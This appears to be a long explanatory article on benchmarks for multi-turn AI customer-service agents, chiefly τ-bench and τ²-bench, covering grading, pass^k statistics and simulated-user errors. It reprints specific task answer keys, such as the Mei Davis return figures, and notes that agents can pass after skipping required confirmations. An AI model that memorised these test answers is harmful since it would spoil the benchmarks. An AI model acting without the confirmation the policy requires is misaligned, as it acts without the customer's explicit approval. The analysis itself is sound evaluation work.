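Two reruns from early 2026 suggest that newer models lose somewhat less accuracy when a task is given in pieces. The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes new tests by Laban's team on the same six tasks, in which the drop was 33%, down from 39%. Performance improved most in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

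Liu and colleagues reran the four right-or-wrong tasks and found less progress. They first put the pieces in a logical order to rule out a confusing sequence as the cause. GPT-4o-mini fell from 86.9 to 53.6, close to the original result. The much newer GPT-5.2 fell further, from about 91 to 48.5 (the paper prints 92.7, but the four task scores average 91.1). DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7 to 60.8. In Python, DeepSeek's model lost about a fifth of its score, in line with the better results from Laban's team, but GPT-5.2 lost more than half, so the improvement in Python did not extend to every new model. Both reruns predate the GPT-6 generation. Training can largely remove the drop from small models, so it may well be smaller in later systems.

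### CRMArena-Pro: facts the agent has to ask for

In the experiments so far, the agent gets the missing facts whatever it does. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent more responsible for getting them. It simulates two companies, one that sells to businesses and one to consumers. Each has a database of customers, orders and support cases in Salesforce, a widely used program for managing customer relations. The benchmark has 19 tasks, such as choosing the right employee for a support case or checking whether a quote follows the pricing rules, with 100 questions per task for each company.

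Many of the questions depend on a company rule. To assign a support case, for example, the agent must pick the employee who has closed the largest number of similar cases, breaking ties first by experience with the product and then by who has the fewest open cases. The one-shot version includes the rule in the question, while in the conversational version the simulated user reveals it gradually. An agent that searches the database without the rule has to make up its own criteria for choosing an employee.

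| Model | Business customers, one-shot | Business customers, conversation | Consumers, one-shot | Consumers, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| o1 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 49.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |

The paper's summary reports a fall from 58% to 35%, but the 58% is for the consumer company and the 35% is for the business one. For the same model at the same company, the fall is 19 or 28 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell most on assigning cases and sales leads at the consumer company, from 90% to 40%.

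Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations. In nine, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed, though with so small a sample the true share of such failures could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. In one, the simulated user had made a mistake. Many of the rest presumably had nothing to do with conversation, since the same model also fails more than 40% of the questions when it has every fact. The better models also tended to ask more questions, but, as in MultiVerse, they differ in general ability too.

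This comparison is less well controlled than the one with the snowballs. CRMArena-Pro has no condition in which the agent receives the simulated user's version of the facts in one message, so rewording may account for some of the fall. The simulated user's prompt even contains an example of bad rewording. The example is meant to show how to leave out a detail, but its user is supposed to want the employee with the shortest handling time, and the opening message it gives asks for the longest. A simulated user that copied this would be fabricating. One mistake in 20 conversations suggests that this seldom happens, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 20%. Later benchmarks put tighter rules on what the simulated user may say, and τ²-bench makes a related comparison by removing the user altogether.

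The prompt also tells the simulated user to reveal information gradually, but not to wait until the agent asks. The simulated user can therefore reveal information too early here as well.

### Scoring the questions themselves

Reading transcripts is slow, and some designers instead score how well the agent asks for missing information. In *InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025), a conversation starts with a vague request that could come from either of two very different people. The simulated user has a goal, an obstacle and five constraints, such as a budget too small for the equipment, and reveals at most one piece of information per message. After each of the agent's messages, an LLM judge checks five yes/no questions about what the agent has uncovered. The conversation ends when all five are satisfied or after ten turns.

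Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, obtaining 4.39 of the five items in 8.0 turns on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in CRMArena-Pro, came last among the commercial models, with 3.63 items in 9.2 turns. An agent can evidently be good at using information and poor at drawing it out. The scores probably overstate how well the agents draw it out, because after two unproductive turns the simulated user starts to drop hints about the items that are still open, so an agent that talks at length without asking anything will still get some of them.

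*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) ties the hidden facts more closely to the task. In one of its 2,620 problems, the user has heard about an upcoming big game and wants to know when it is. The user has in mind a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October, but is supposed to mention these details only as the agent asks for them. The agent has 48 functions to choose from and can't call the right one without knowing the sport and the team. The simulated user then makes up two further requests based on the conversation so far.

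Of nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best resolved 69.6% of individual requests. The highest share of conversations in which all three requests succeeded was 39.8%. All nine models did worse on the follow-up requests than on the first, even though the designers deliberately made only the first one vague. Missing information is therefore not the only difficulty, and the success rates alone do not distinguish an agent that failed to ask from one that asked and then called the wrong function.

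## τ-bench: a customer, a rulebook and a database

τ-bench gives the agent the company's rules at the start. The customer knows only what a customer normally would: who they are, what they want and what they would settle for instead. In CRMArena-Pro, the customer holds the rules and the agent has to get them by asking. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and released it in June 2024. The name tau comes from the initials of tool, agent and user.

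### A shop and an airline

The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach this data only through tools. In the shop, seven tools change the database, for example by cancelling an order or exchanging an item. Another eight look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human.

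The agent's prompt contains a written policy a few pages long. The shop's agent must identify each customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so it needs to hear everything the customer wants before it acts.

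The software enforces some of the rules. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order has not arrived. Other rules depend entirely on the agent, especially at the airline. In economy class, a regular member gets one free checked bag, a silver member gets two, and each extra bag costs $50. The booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so an agent that charges a silver member for the second bag gets no error.

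GPT-4 plays the customer and sees neither the policy nor the agent's tool calls. Besides the user instruction, it gets standing rules (reprinted by Shim and colleagues) to write one line at a time, not give everything away at once, and not invent facts. When the customer has nothing more to ask for, GPT-4 sends a stop signal, which ends the conversation and starts the grading. The agent can take at most 30 actions per task, counting both messages and tool calls.

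Yao and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the full state. The state has two parts: the contents of the database, and the customer's instruction together with the conversation so far. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent cannot see the database or the instruction directly. At each step it either calls a tool or writes to the customer, and it sees only the tool's output or the customer's reply.

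In τ-bench, the same tool call on the same database always gives the same result, but the simulated customer's replies vary from run to run. The researchers also set the temperature to zero for the agent and one for the customer. Most of the variation between runs of the same task therefore probably began with the customer's wording.

### Mei Davis returns a water bottle

One of the shop's customers is Mei Davis, in zip code 80217. According to her instruction, she wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

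A good agent looks her up by name and zip code and finds the delivered order that contains all three items. Because the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, Mei cannot have both. She doesn't know this, so the agent has to tell her.

It also has to work out what each choice would save. Returning the bottle saves its price, $54.04. For the exchange, the agent has to find the cheapest in-stock version of both the pet bed and the chair, then add up the two price differences, which come to $41.64. Once Mei hears the two figures, she should pick the return. The agent then lists the details, waits for her to say yes, and calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

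The answer key for this task consists of that one call and the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent should make no other change to the database.

### Two checks, multiplied

τ-bench scores each conversation with a reward r, the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, the final-state check, is 1 if the final database is identical to the required one and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if both checks succeed, so there is no partial credit. An agent that returns Mei's bottle but never mentions the $41.64 scores 0, as does an agent that does nothing.

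Neither check depends on how the agent reached its result. The agent can ask its questions in any order, look up orders it doesn't need, and phrase its replies as it likes. No LLM judges the conversation, so the biases GPT-4 showed as a judge in MT-Bench do not arise. But the output check is a plain text search, so an agent fails if it tells Mei she would save "about $42" and passes if it prints 41.64 in a muddled sentence.

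A run of Mei's task recorded in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of τ-bench agents, shows why both checks are necessary. The agent promised Mei both the return and the exchange. The return went through, but the exchange then produced an error. If the refund went to the right card, the final database matched the required one, so only the output check could catch the agent's mistake of never telling Mei that she had to choose. If the agent had tried the exchange first, the return would have failed instead and the database would have been wrong.

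Even with both checks, an agent can pass after breaking the rules. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues the return without asking Mei to confirm it. They call a reward of 1 necessary but perhaps not sufficient for a successful conversation.

### Ruling out a second outcome

The final-state check is fair only if each task has exactly one correct final database state. If an instruction does not say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated user may choose PayPal in one run and a credit card in the next, and the final databases will differ. An agent that did exactly what the customer asked in both runs would then fail one of them.

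The instructions therefore settle such choices in advance. Mei has to request the exchange and the return together because an agent that heard only about the exchange might complete it at once, which would make the return impossible. Another customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to swap his keyboard for a full-size one with clicky switches and a multicoloured backlight. That model is out of stock, but the shop has two other clicky full-size keyboards, one with a white backlight for $244.91 and one with no backlight for $269.16. Without further guidance, the simulated user could reasonably take either. The instruction states that he would prefer no backlight, which leaves one correct keyboard.

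To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues wrote a draft instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo on it, read the conversation, and fixed any gap they noticed. They repeated this until they were sure that no ambiguity remained. They also ran every shop task at least 40 times with the same agent and checked all those with few or no successes, because a task that a capable agent never solves may be very hard or may have a wrong answer key, and someone has to read it to tell which. The trial runs also made the answer keys easier to write, since the researchers could copy an agent's actions and correct them instead of starting from scratch.

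This procedure works best for faults that GPT-4-turbo runs into. An agent that asks different questions may uncover a choice that the instruction leaves open. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that using one model to tune the instructions introduces some bias. The procedure also missed many faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known issues in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

### All of k attempts: pass^k

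A company that uses an agent to serve customers needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks.

The name is adapted from pass@k, an older measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses pass@k for programs, where it makes sense to generate ten versions, run the tests and keep one that works. This doesn't suit customer service, because a customer whose flight an agent has wrongly cancelled can't choose a better attempt.

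If an agent solves a certain task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task k times in a row with probability p^k. It solves the task at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, only that the agent succeeded in c of n trials. To estimate p^k, consider every possible group of k trials among the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. Each group is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the share of all-success groups is correct on average. The same reasoning, applied to groups that contain only failures, gives pass@k:

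- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent solves a task in 6 of 8 trials, the estimate of pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them include only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4, however, is 1, because only two trials failed and any four must therefore include at least one success.

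Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. Here it gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32, instead of 0.21. The bias arises because an observed rate above the true one raises the estimate more than an equally large shortfall lowers it. For pass@k, the same shortcut gives figures that are too low on average.

The group method estimates pass^4 as zero when an agent succeeds in 3 of 8 trials, because no group of four contains only successes. But an agent with a true success rate of 3 in 8 would succeed four times in a row about 2% of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark of business tasks, uses the shortcut for this reason and accepts its bias.

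### Why 61% did not become 2%

GPT-4o, the best model in the original paper, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard for it, its chance of solving one eight times in a row would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues reported a pass^8 of just under 25%.

The difference arises because pass^k averages p^k over the tasks, and the easy tasks contribute most of that average. If GPT-4o had solved a quarter of the tasks every time and each of the others 48% of the time, its average would have been 61% and its pass^8 about 25%. Nearly all of that 25% would have come from the easy quarter, since 0.48⁸ is only 0.3%. The real tasks were surely less neatly divided, but their difficulty must have varied widely. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states the general rule that, compared with equal difficulty, hidden differences between trials raise the chance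 that all succeed and lower the chance that at least one does.

Figures that Yao and colleagues later published with their code allow a closer look. For GPT-4o in the shop, they compare with equal difficulty as follows:

| Attempts (k) | Reported pass^k | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 13.3% |

The first two rows are enough to estimate how much p varies across tasks. Since pass^2 is the average of p², subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance, 0.491 − 0.604² = 0.126. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 36 percentage points. If GPT-4o had solved some tasks every time and the rest never, the standard deviation would have been 49 points and pass^k would have stayed at 60.4% for every k. So the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and GPT-4o was also inconsistent on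 many of them.

Yao and colleagues say in their launch post that the agent has only a 25% chance of resolving all eight cases of the same issue with different customers. That holds for an issue picked at random. For a particular issue, the chance may be close to 100% or close to zero, and a company could learn which issues are safe to hand over. The eight customers are also less different than the post implies. They share a name, an order and an instruction, and differ only in their wording, whereas eight real people with the same problem would vary more.

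Running each task more often makes these averages more precise only up to a point, because repetition evens out the luck of individual runs but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates these two sources of variation. If GPT-4o's 60.4% is read as a forecast for similar shop tasks, the choice of tasks alone leaves a margin of about 6.5 points either way, given a spread of 36 points over 115 tasks. The same calculation for GPT-4o on the 50 airline tasks gives nearly 9 points. Both margins assume that the tasks are random draws from a larger pool, but the designers wrote them by hand, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

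### Scores, failures and costs in 2024

The researchers tested twelve models, with at least three trials per task. These are the pass^1 scores of eight of them:

| Model | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Large | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7% | 31.6% |
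| Llama 3 70B | 14.8% | 14.4% |

Most models did worse on the airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated. Mixtral was an exception. It came close to GPT-4-turbo on those tasks, although it solved fewer than a third as many of the shop tasks. One possible reason is that some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid. When the agent should refuse, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does little can pass.

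These scores are now out of date. Sierra later reported that the best models had scored above 80% on the retail tasks, and that Anthropic had started discussing pass^k in the documents it publishes with its models.

To learn what went wrong, Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o run of each shop task and read the 40 that failed. In four of them, the cause was a typo or an ambiguity in the user instruction, which they then corrected. They attributed the other 36 to the agent:

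| Kind of failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument: the right tool with wrong details | 12 | exchanging a lamp for one that is no dimmer |
| Wrong information given to the customer | 8 | leaving out a tracking number the customer asked for |
| Wrong decision: misunderstanding or ignoring a rule | 9 | exchanging one item when two had to go together |
| Request only partly resolved | 7 | correcting the address on one order but not the other |

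The example of a wrong decision is Yusuf Rossi's task. He wanted to exchange both the keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. He opened by asking about "a couple of exchanges" but then described only the keyboard. The agent found the right replacement, got his confirmation and made the exchange, which used up the one exchange the order allowed. When he brought up the thermostat, the tool returned an error and the agent transferred him to a human. The agent had skipped a step in the policy, which tells it to have customers confirm that they have named every item. A one-shot test with both items in the first message could not have caught this mistake.

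Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's prompt to see how much the agents relied on it. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while that of GPT-3.5, which had hardly managed to apply the rules when it had them, went from 10.8% to 9.6%. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o lost 4.4 points and GPT-3.5 5.5. The researchers infer that agents in the shop succeed mostly through common sense and may make little use of the policy.

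That inference is weaker than it looks, because the agents could still read the descriptions of their tools. The exchange tool's description, printed in the paper, says that an order allows only one return or exchange and that the agent must get an explicit yes. These are two of the shop's most important rules, and agents could still read them after the policy was removed. A cleaner experiment would have stripped the tool descriptions as well.

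A shop conversation cost $0.38 for GPT-4o as the agent and $0.23 for GPT-4 as the customer. About 96% of the agent's cost was for input, mainly the long policy and the tool descriptions. The paper says that one trial of each task costs around $200, but 115 tasks at $0.61 come to about $70, so $200 is closer to the cost of three trials. Measuring pass^8 on all the shop tasks would have cost about $560 per model. Although this is a modest sum for a company, repeated trials still seem to be the exception. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the average success rate, too often from a single run.

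### The customer who chose the wrong lamp

Yao and colleagues name three weaknesses of their simulated user. Its instruction may contain typos or ambiguities. It has no access to the company's rules, so Yusuf agreed to exchange only the keyboard without realising that this would prevent him from exchanging the thermostat. The model that plays the user may also reason badly, forget things or stray from the instruction. They reply that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that the agent has to cope with all of them.

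This reply is convincing for Yusuf, because few shoppers know how many exchanges an order allows and it is the agent's job to tell them. It is less convincing for the lamp in the table above.

The customer in that task, Mei Kovacs, has a lamp of medium brightness and wants a dimmer one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent offered her two lamps with AC adapters, one of medium brightness and one of low brightness, which was the correct answer. She chose the medium one, the agent made the exchange she asked for, and the run failed. Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's failure to find the right lamp, and mention elsewhere that the customer approved the wrong one without checking. The agent should not have offered a lamp that was no dimmer than the old one, but it also offered the right one, and the customer chose against her own instruction.

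In τ-bench, the answer key follows from the simulated user's written instruction and stays the same whatever the user says in the conversation. If the user strays from the instruction and picks the brighter lamp, an agent that sends it scores zero, although a real shop should send the lamp its customer picked. The simulated user's mistakes therefore do more harm than the same mistakes by a real customer.

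In the address example, the simulated user, Mei Patel, was told to get the address corrected on all her orders. But she asked the agent to correct her user address and "the order address" just after they had discussed a single order. The agent did that and left her other order unchanged. It had already opened that order and could have noticed the same wrong address there, so the user and the agent again share the fault.

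Other slips by the simulated user do no harm. Early in the lamp conversation, the agent asked Mei Kovacs for her email address. The instruction did not contain one, so the simulated user made one up from her user ID, which broke one of the standing rules. The agent found no account under that address, asked for her name and zip code instead, and carried on.

In the final version of their paper, Yao and colleagues blame the simulated user for at most 4% of the 50 failed airline runs they sampled. That figure depends on how one assigns blame when both sides have made a mistake, as with the lamp. They also tried having the simulated user reason before each reply, or having a language model check its messages before the agent saw them. The same GPT-4o agent's success rate on the airline tasks ranged from 30.0% when the simulated user reasoned first to 40.6% when it revised its messages after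 a check. With three trials of 50 tasks, chance could account for much of that range, but the range is as wide as some of the gaps between models in the 2024 table.

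## τ²-bench: a user who also has tools

Yao and colleagues tried to make the simulated customer more reliable by having it reason before each reply, or by checking its messages. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), most of them also at Sierra, instead gave the customer a simulated phone in *τ²-Bench*. In the benchmark's new telecom domain, the customer calls because the phone has stopped working properly. The agent cannot operate the phone itself, so it has to find out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair.

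τ²-bench calls this arrangement dual control, meaning that both the agent and the user can change the environment. Its formal model is a decentralized version of the one behind τ-bench, with two players who each have their own tools. Each player sees only what its own tools return and what the other player writes. One player acts at a time, and a single reward at the end depends on whether the phone works.

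### Two sets of tools

The agent has 13 tools and a company database of four customers, nine phone lines and five plans. It can look up an account, enable roaming on a line, add data to a plan or send a payment request. The customer has 30 tools. Half read the phone's state, such as its status bar, SIM card status or connection speed, and half change it, for example by turning airplane mode on or off or restarting the device. The agent learns the result of a customer's tool call only if the customer reports it.

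Some repairs need both the agent and the customer to act. If the company has suspended a line over an unpaid bill, the agent sends a payment request, the customer accepts it and pays, the agent checks the payment and lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone. If either of them skips a step, the phone still has no service.

### Repairing John Smith's phone

Each fault in the telecom domain consists of three kinds of function. Setup functions break the phone, solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, and assertion functions test whether the repair worked. In one task that combines two faults, the setup functions turn on airplane mode and unseat the SIM card. The solution functions toggle airplane mode and reseat the card, and the assertion checks that the phone's service status is "connected".

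The user instruction contains John's name, his number and his complaint that the phone has shown "No Service" for the past few hours. It doesn't mention airplane mode or the SIM card. He should express mild frustration if the first fix fails, and he will consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

In the run printed in the paper, the agent finds John's account and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. John, the simulated user, calls a tool that returns ten lines about the phone's connections. Two adjacent lines show that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid. John answers only what the agent asked, saying that airplane mode is on and there are no bars. He turns airplane mode off, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, John finds that the phone doesn't recognize it, and the agent has him take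 it out and put it back in. The status bar now shows full signal, John thanks the agent and ends the conversation, and the assertion holds.

The agent had to ask about the SIM card separately, although the simulated user had already seen the answer. An agent with direct access to the phone would have seen both faults at once.

The final-state check is looser here than in τ-bench, where the whole database had to match the required one. An agent that told John to restart his phone first would still pass. But an agent can also pass after changing settings it had no reason to change, as long as no assertion covers them.

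### How 15 groups of faults make 2,285 tasks

Barres and colleagues sorted the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that exclude each other in the same group. A program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group and combining their functions. Groups of n₁, n₂, n₃, … faults give (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₃ + 1)… possible combinations, where the added 1 counts the option of taking nothing from that group. For example, three groups of two faults each give 27 combinations, one of which leaves the phone working.

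The program must restrict how it mixes the groups, because fifteen groups with just one fault each would already give 32,768 combinations, far more than the 2,285 tasks in the full set. According to *Tau3 Bench*, an online guide to the benchmark's code, the program builds a separate family of tasks for each of three complaints: no service, bad mobile data, and picture messages that won't send. It also discards combinations that don't fit the complaint, such as a mobile data task without a mobile data fault.

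Mobile data needs cellular service, and picture messages need both, so when a customer can't send a photo, the agent may have to rule out all three kinds of fault. Tasks about service take 2.3 actions on average, tasks about mobile data 4.3, and tasks about picture messages 6.0, with a maximum of 12.

The program then tests every task by breaking the phone, applying the solution and confirming that all the assertions hold. It also confirms that they don't all hold before the last step of the solution, so no fault in the task is superfluous. These tests guarantee that each task has a solution, which Yao and colleagues could establish for τ-bench only by running agents and reading the conversations. The tests can't detect a confusing user instruction, and Barres and colleagues still revised the tools, the faults and the agent's manual by hand.

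τ²-bench uses 114 of the 2,285 tasks, chosen to balance the complaints and the number of faults. Each has two to nine faults, and 72 have at most four. Running the full set would cost about 20 times as much.

In a few tasks, the agent can't repair the phone. For instance, if someone has locked the SIM card by entering the wrong PIN, the manual requires the agent to transfer the customer to a human. *Tau3 Bench* counts 32 such tasks in the full set and reports that the grader also checks whether the agent made the transfer, but the τ²-bench paper says that telecom tasks use only assertions.

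### What the tools prevent

In τ-bench, the user instruction has to contain every fact an agent might ask about, or the simulated user may invent one, as it did with Mei Kovacs's email address. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the user's phone holds most of these facts. If the agent asks whether data saver mode is on, the simulated user can check with a tool, even if the designers never expected the question.

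The phone also makes it harder for the simulated user to leak the answer. John can't reveal at the start that his SIM card is loose, because nothing he has been given mentions it. He can find out only by calling a tool, and his standing rules allow that only when the agent asks. The rule is necessary because GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that plays the customer, can surely identify airplane mode as a cause of lost service and could otherwise repair the phone by itself. Another rule limits the customer to one action at a time. If the agent sends a list of five things to try, the customer has to ask for them one by one.

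These safeguards still depend on a language model to call the tool and report the result correctly. When Sierra announced the benchmark, it promised that the simulator "won't invent device settings that don't exist". But Jain and Sandhu, testing other models in the customer's role, recorded one that said it was turning off airplane mode without calling the tool, so the phone stayed as it was. Another gave its name and number before the agent had asked for either, which no phone tool could prevent. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, revises the rules for the telecom customer based on an analysis of failures. The customer must always call the tool before describing the phone's status, and must not end the conversation at a "good" connection speed if the goal is "excellent".

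### Taking the user away

GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks as the agent, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42% of the telecom tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To find out how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent gets at the start | Who operates the phone |
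|---|---|---|
| Default | the manual | the customer |
| No user | the manual and a ticket with the problem, the customer's details and the goal | the agent |
| Known plan | the manual and the list of tool calls that solve the task | the customer |

Adding the customer lowered GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Their default scores imply that the two models solved about 52% and 67% of the tasks without the customer. GPT-4.1 therefore failed about 48% of the tasks even when it controlled the phone, a larger loss than the 18 points from adding the customer.

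The comparison shows that agents which could repair a phone themselves often couldn't get a customer to do it. But it may not separate failures of reasoning from failures of communication and coordination as clearly as the paper says, because removing the customer changes several things at once. The agent no longer has to give instructions. It reads all ten lines of the network status instead of the two facts that John passes on. It also learns from the ticket at the outset what counts as success, whereas in the default condition it may never learn that the customer will accept only an "excellent" speed. And there is no simulated user to make mistakes.

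Mistakes by the simulated user probably explain only a small part of the drop. In the hand-checked sample described below, 6% of telecom conversations contained an error serious enough to prevent success. Errors at that rate could lower a score by at most 6 points, and by 3 or 4 if they were equally common in conversations the agent would have failed anyway. The effects of the other changes are harder to separate. A fourth condition, in which the agent received the ticket but the customer still operated the phone, would have shown how much of the drop came from collecting the facts and how much from guiding the customer.

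An agent given the known plan doesn't have to diagnose the problem, but it still has to talk with the customer. Both models did better with the plan than in the default condition, and o4-mini improved more, so diagnosis was part of the difficulty even when the agent had to work with a customer. This result depends on the manual. When Barres and colleagues replaced it with a version that set out the troubleshooting step by step, both models did slightly better in the default and no-user conditions but worse with the known plan. They guess that a second set of directions confused agents that already had the solution.

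Longer repairs were hard in every condition. When working with a customer, both models scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Working without a customer raised scores by 30 or 40 points on short tasks, but by less than 20 on long ones. Scores near zero have little room to fall, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that customers are easier to guide through long repairs.

### An office administrator and a retired librarian

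Some of the telecom customers also have a persona, a short description of who they are, and the rest have none. The easy persona is a patient 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills who gives detailed feedback on every instruction. The hard persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. She doesn't understand terms like "VPN", interrupts with anxious questions, and worries about losing her photos when asked to restart the phone.

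As expected, agents tended to do better with the office administrator than with the librarian. Surprisingly, they did no better with customers who had no persona than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse. Barres and colleagues conclude that developers should test their systems with well-defined personas before release.

One possible reason for the surprise is that the easy persona, besides describing the customer's skill, includes instructions to confirm understanding and report back in detail. An agent needs this from a customer whose phone it can't see. A customer without a persona has no such instructions. Chance may also be responsible. Each task has only one persona, so the three kinds of customer come with different tasks, about 38 of each if the split is even. With so few tasks, an average can easily be off by 10 points or more. Running every task with all three kinds of customer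 would remove the differences between the groups' tasks.

Even the librarian is easier to help than many real people. Once she agrees to reseat her SIM card, she does it with a single function call, and she never opens the wrong menu or inserts the card upside down. The tools keep the simulated user consistent with the phone's state, but they also make it unrealistically competent. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice.

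### Errors found by hand

Barres and colleagues measured how often the simulated user went wrong by having two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They had already corrected the shop and airline tasks so that faulty tasks would not count against the simulated user. The annotators checked whether each customer message followed the general rules, followed the user instruction, used the tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. An error was critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and benign otherwise.

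| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Shop | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

According to the caption of the paper's table, annotators reported no critical errors in the telecom domain, but the table lists three. The introduction and main text also give a critical error rate of 6%, so the caption is probably wrong.

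Many of the airline and shop errors were breaches of the conversation rules, such as sending a message and a tool call together. These were mostly benign. Critical errors usually came from failing to follow part of the instruction or ending the conversation too soon. One airline customer was supposed to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent offered to look for other flights, the customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could neither search for flights nor transfer the customer to a human.

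Fabrication accounted for 15 of the 47 airline errors and 2 of the 20 shop errors, but none of the telecom errors, as one would expect if the phone supplies the facts. In all eight telecom errors, the agent offered to transfer the customer to a human, and the customer accepted and ended the conversation before the agent could make the transfer. The error was critical only if the task required a transfer.

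Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to the tools. The overall difference is too large to be chance, but the difference in critical errors, three in 50 conversations compared with six in 50, could be. Telecom customers also have a simpler role. John Smith wants a signal, while an airline customer may have a budget, a seating preference, a second passenger to drop if the price is too high, and only one acceptable way to pay. Giving tools to the shop and airline customers would be a fairer test, which Barres and colleagues leave to future work. Their annotators also recorded no premature disclosure in telecom, but Jain and Sandhu found that it was common there when they looked for it specifically.

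### How high a perfect agent could score

Critical errors limit what any agent can achieve. Suppose that 13% of airline conversations are unwinnable and that the errors strike at random, independently in each attempt. An agent that never makes a mistake would then pass 87% of the time. Its pass^4 would be 0.87⁴, or about 57%. The same calculation for all three domains gives these ceilings:

| Domain | Unwinnable conversations | Highest pass^1 | Highest pass^4 |
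|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 13% | 87% | 57% |
| Shop | 12% | 88% | 60% |
| Telecom | 6% | 94% | 78% |

The 57% ceiling on pass^4 assumes that the simulated user is equally likely to ruin every task. As with GPT-4o's scores in the shop, differences between tasks would raise the ceiling, up to 87% if the simulated user ruined the same airline tasks every time. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since some instructions are easier to forget than others, and the researchers ran the simulated user at temperature zero, which makes it more likely to repeat a mistake. So 57% is the lowest the ceiling could be for an error rate of 13%, but that rate is itself uncertain. With 13 errors in 100 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%, which would put the lowest possible ceiling anywhere from 75% down to 39%.

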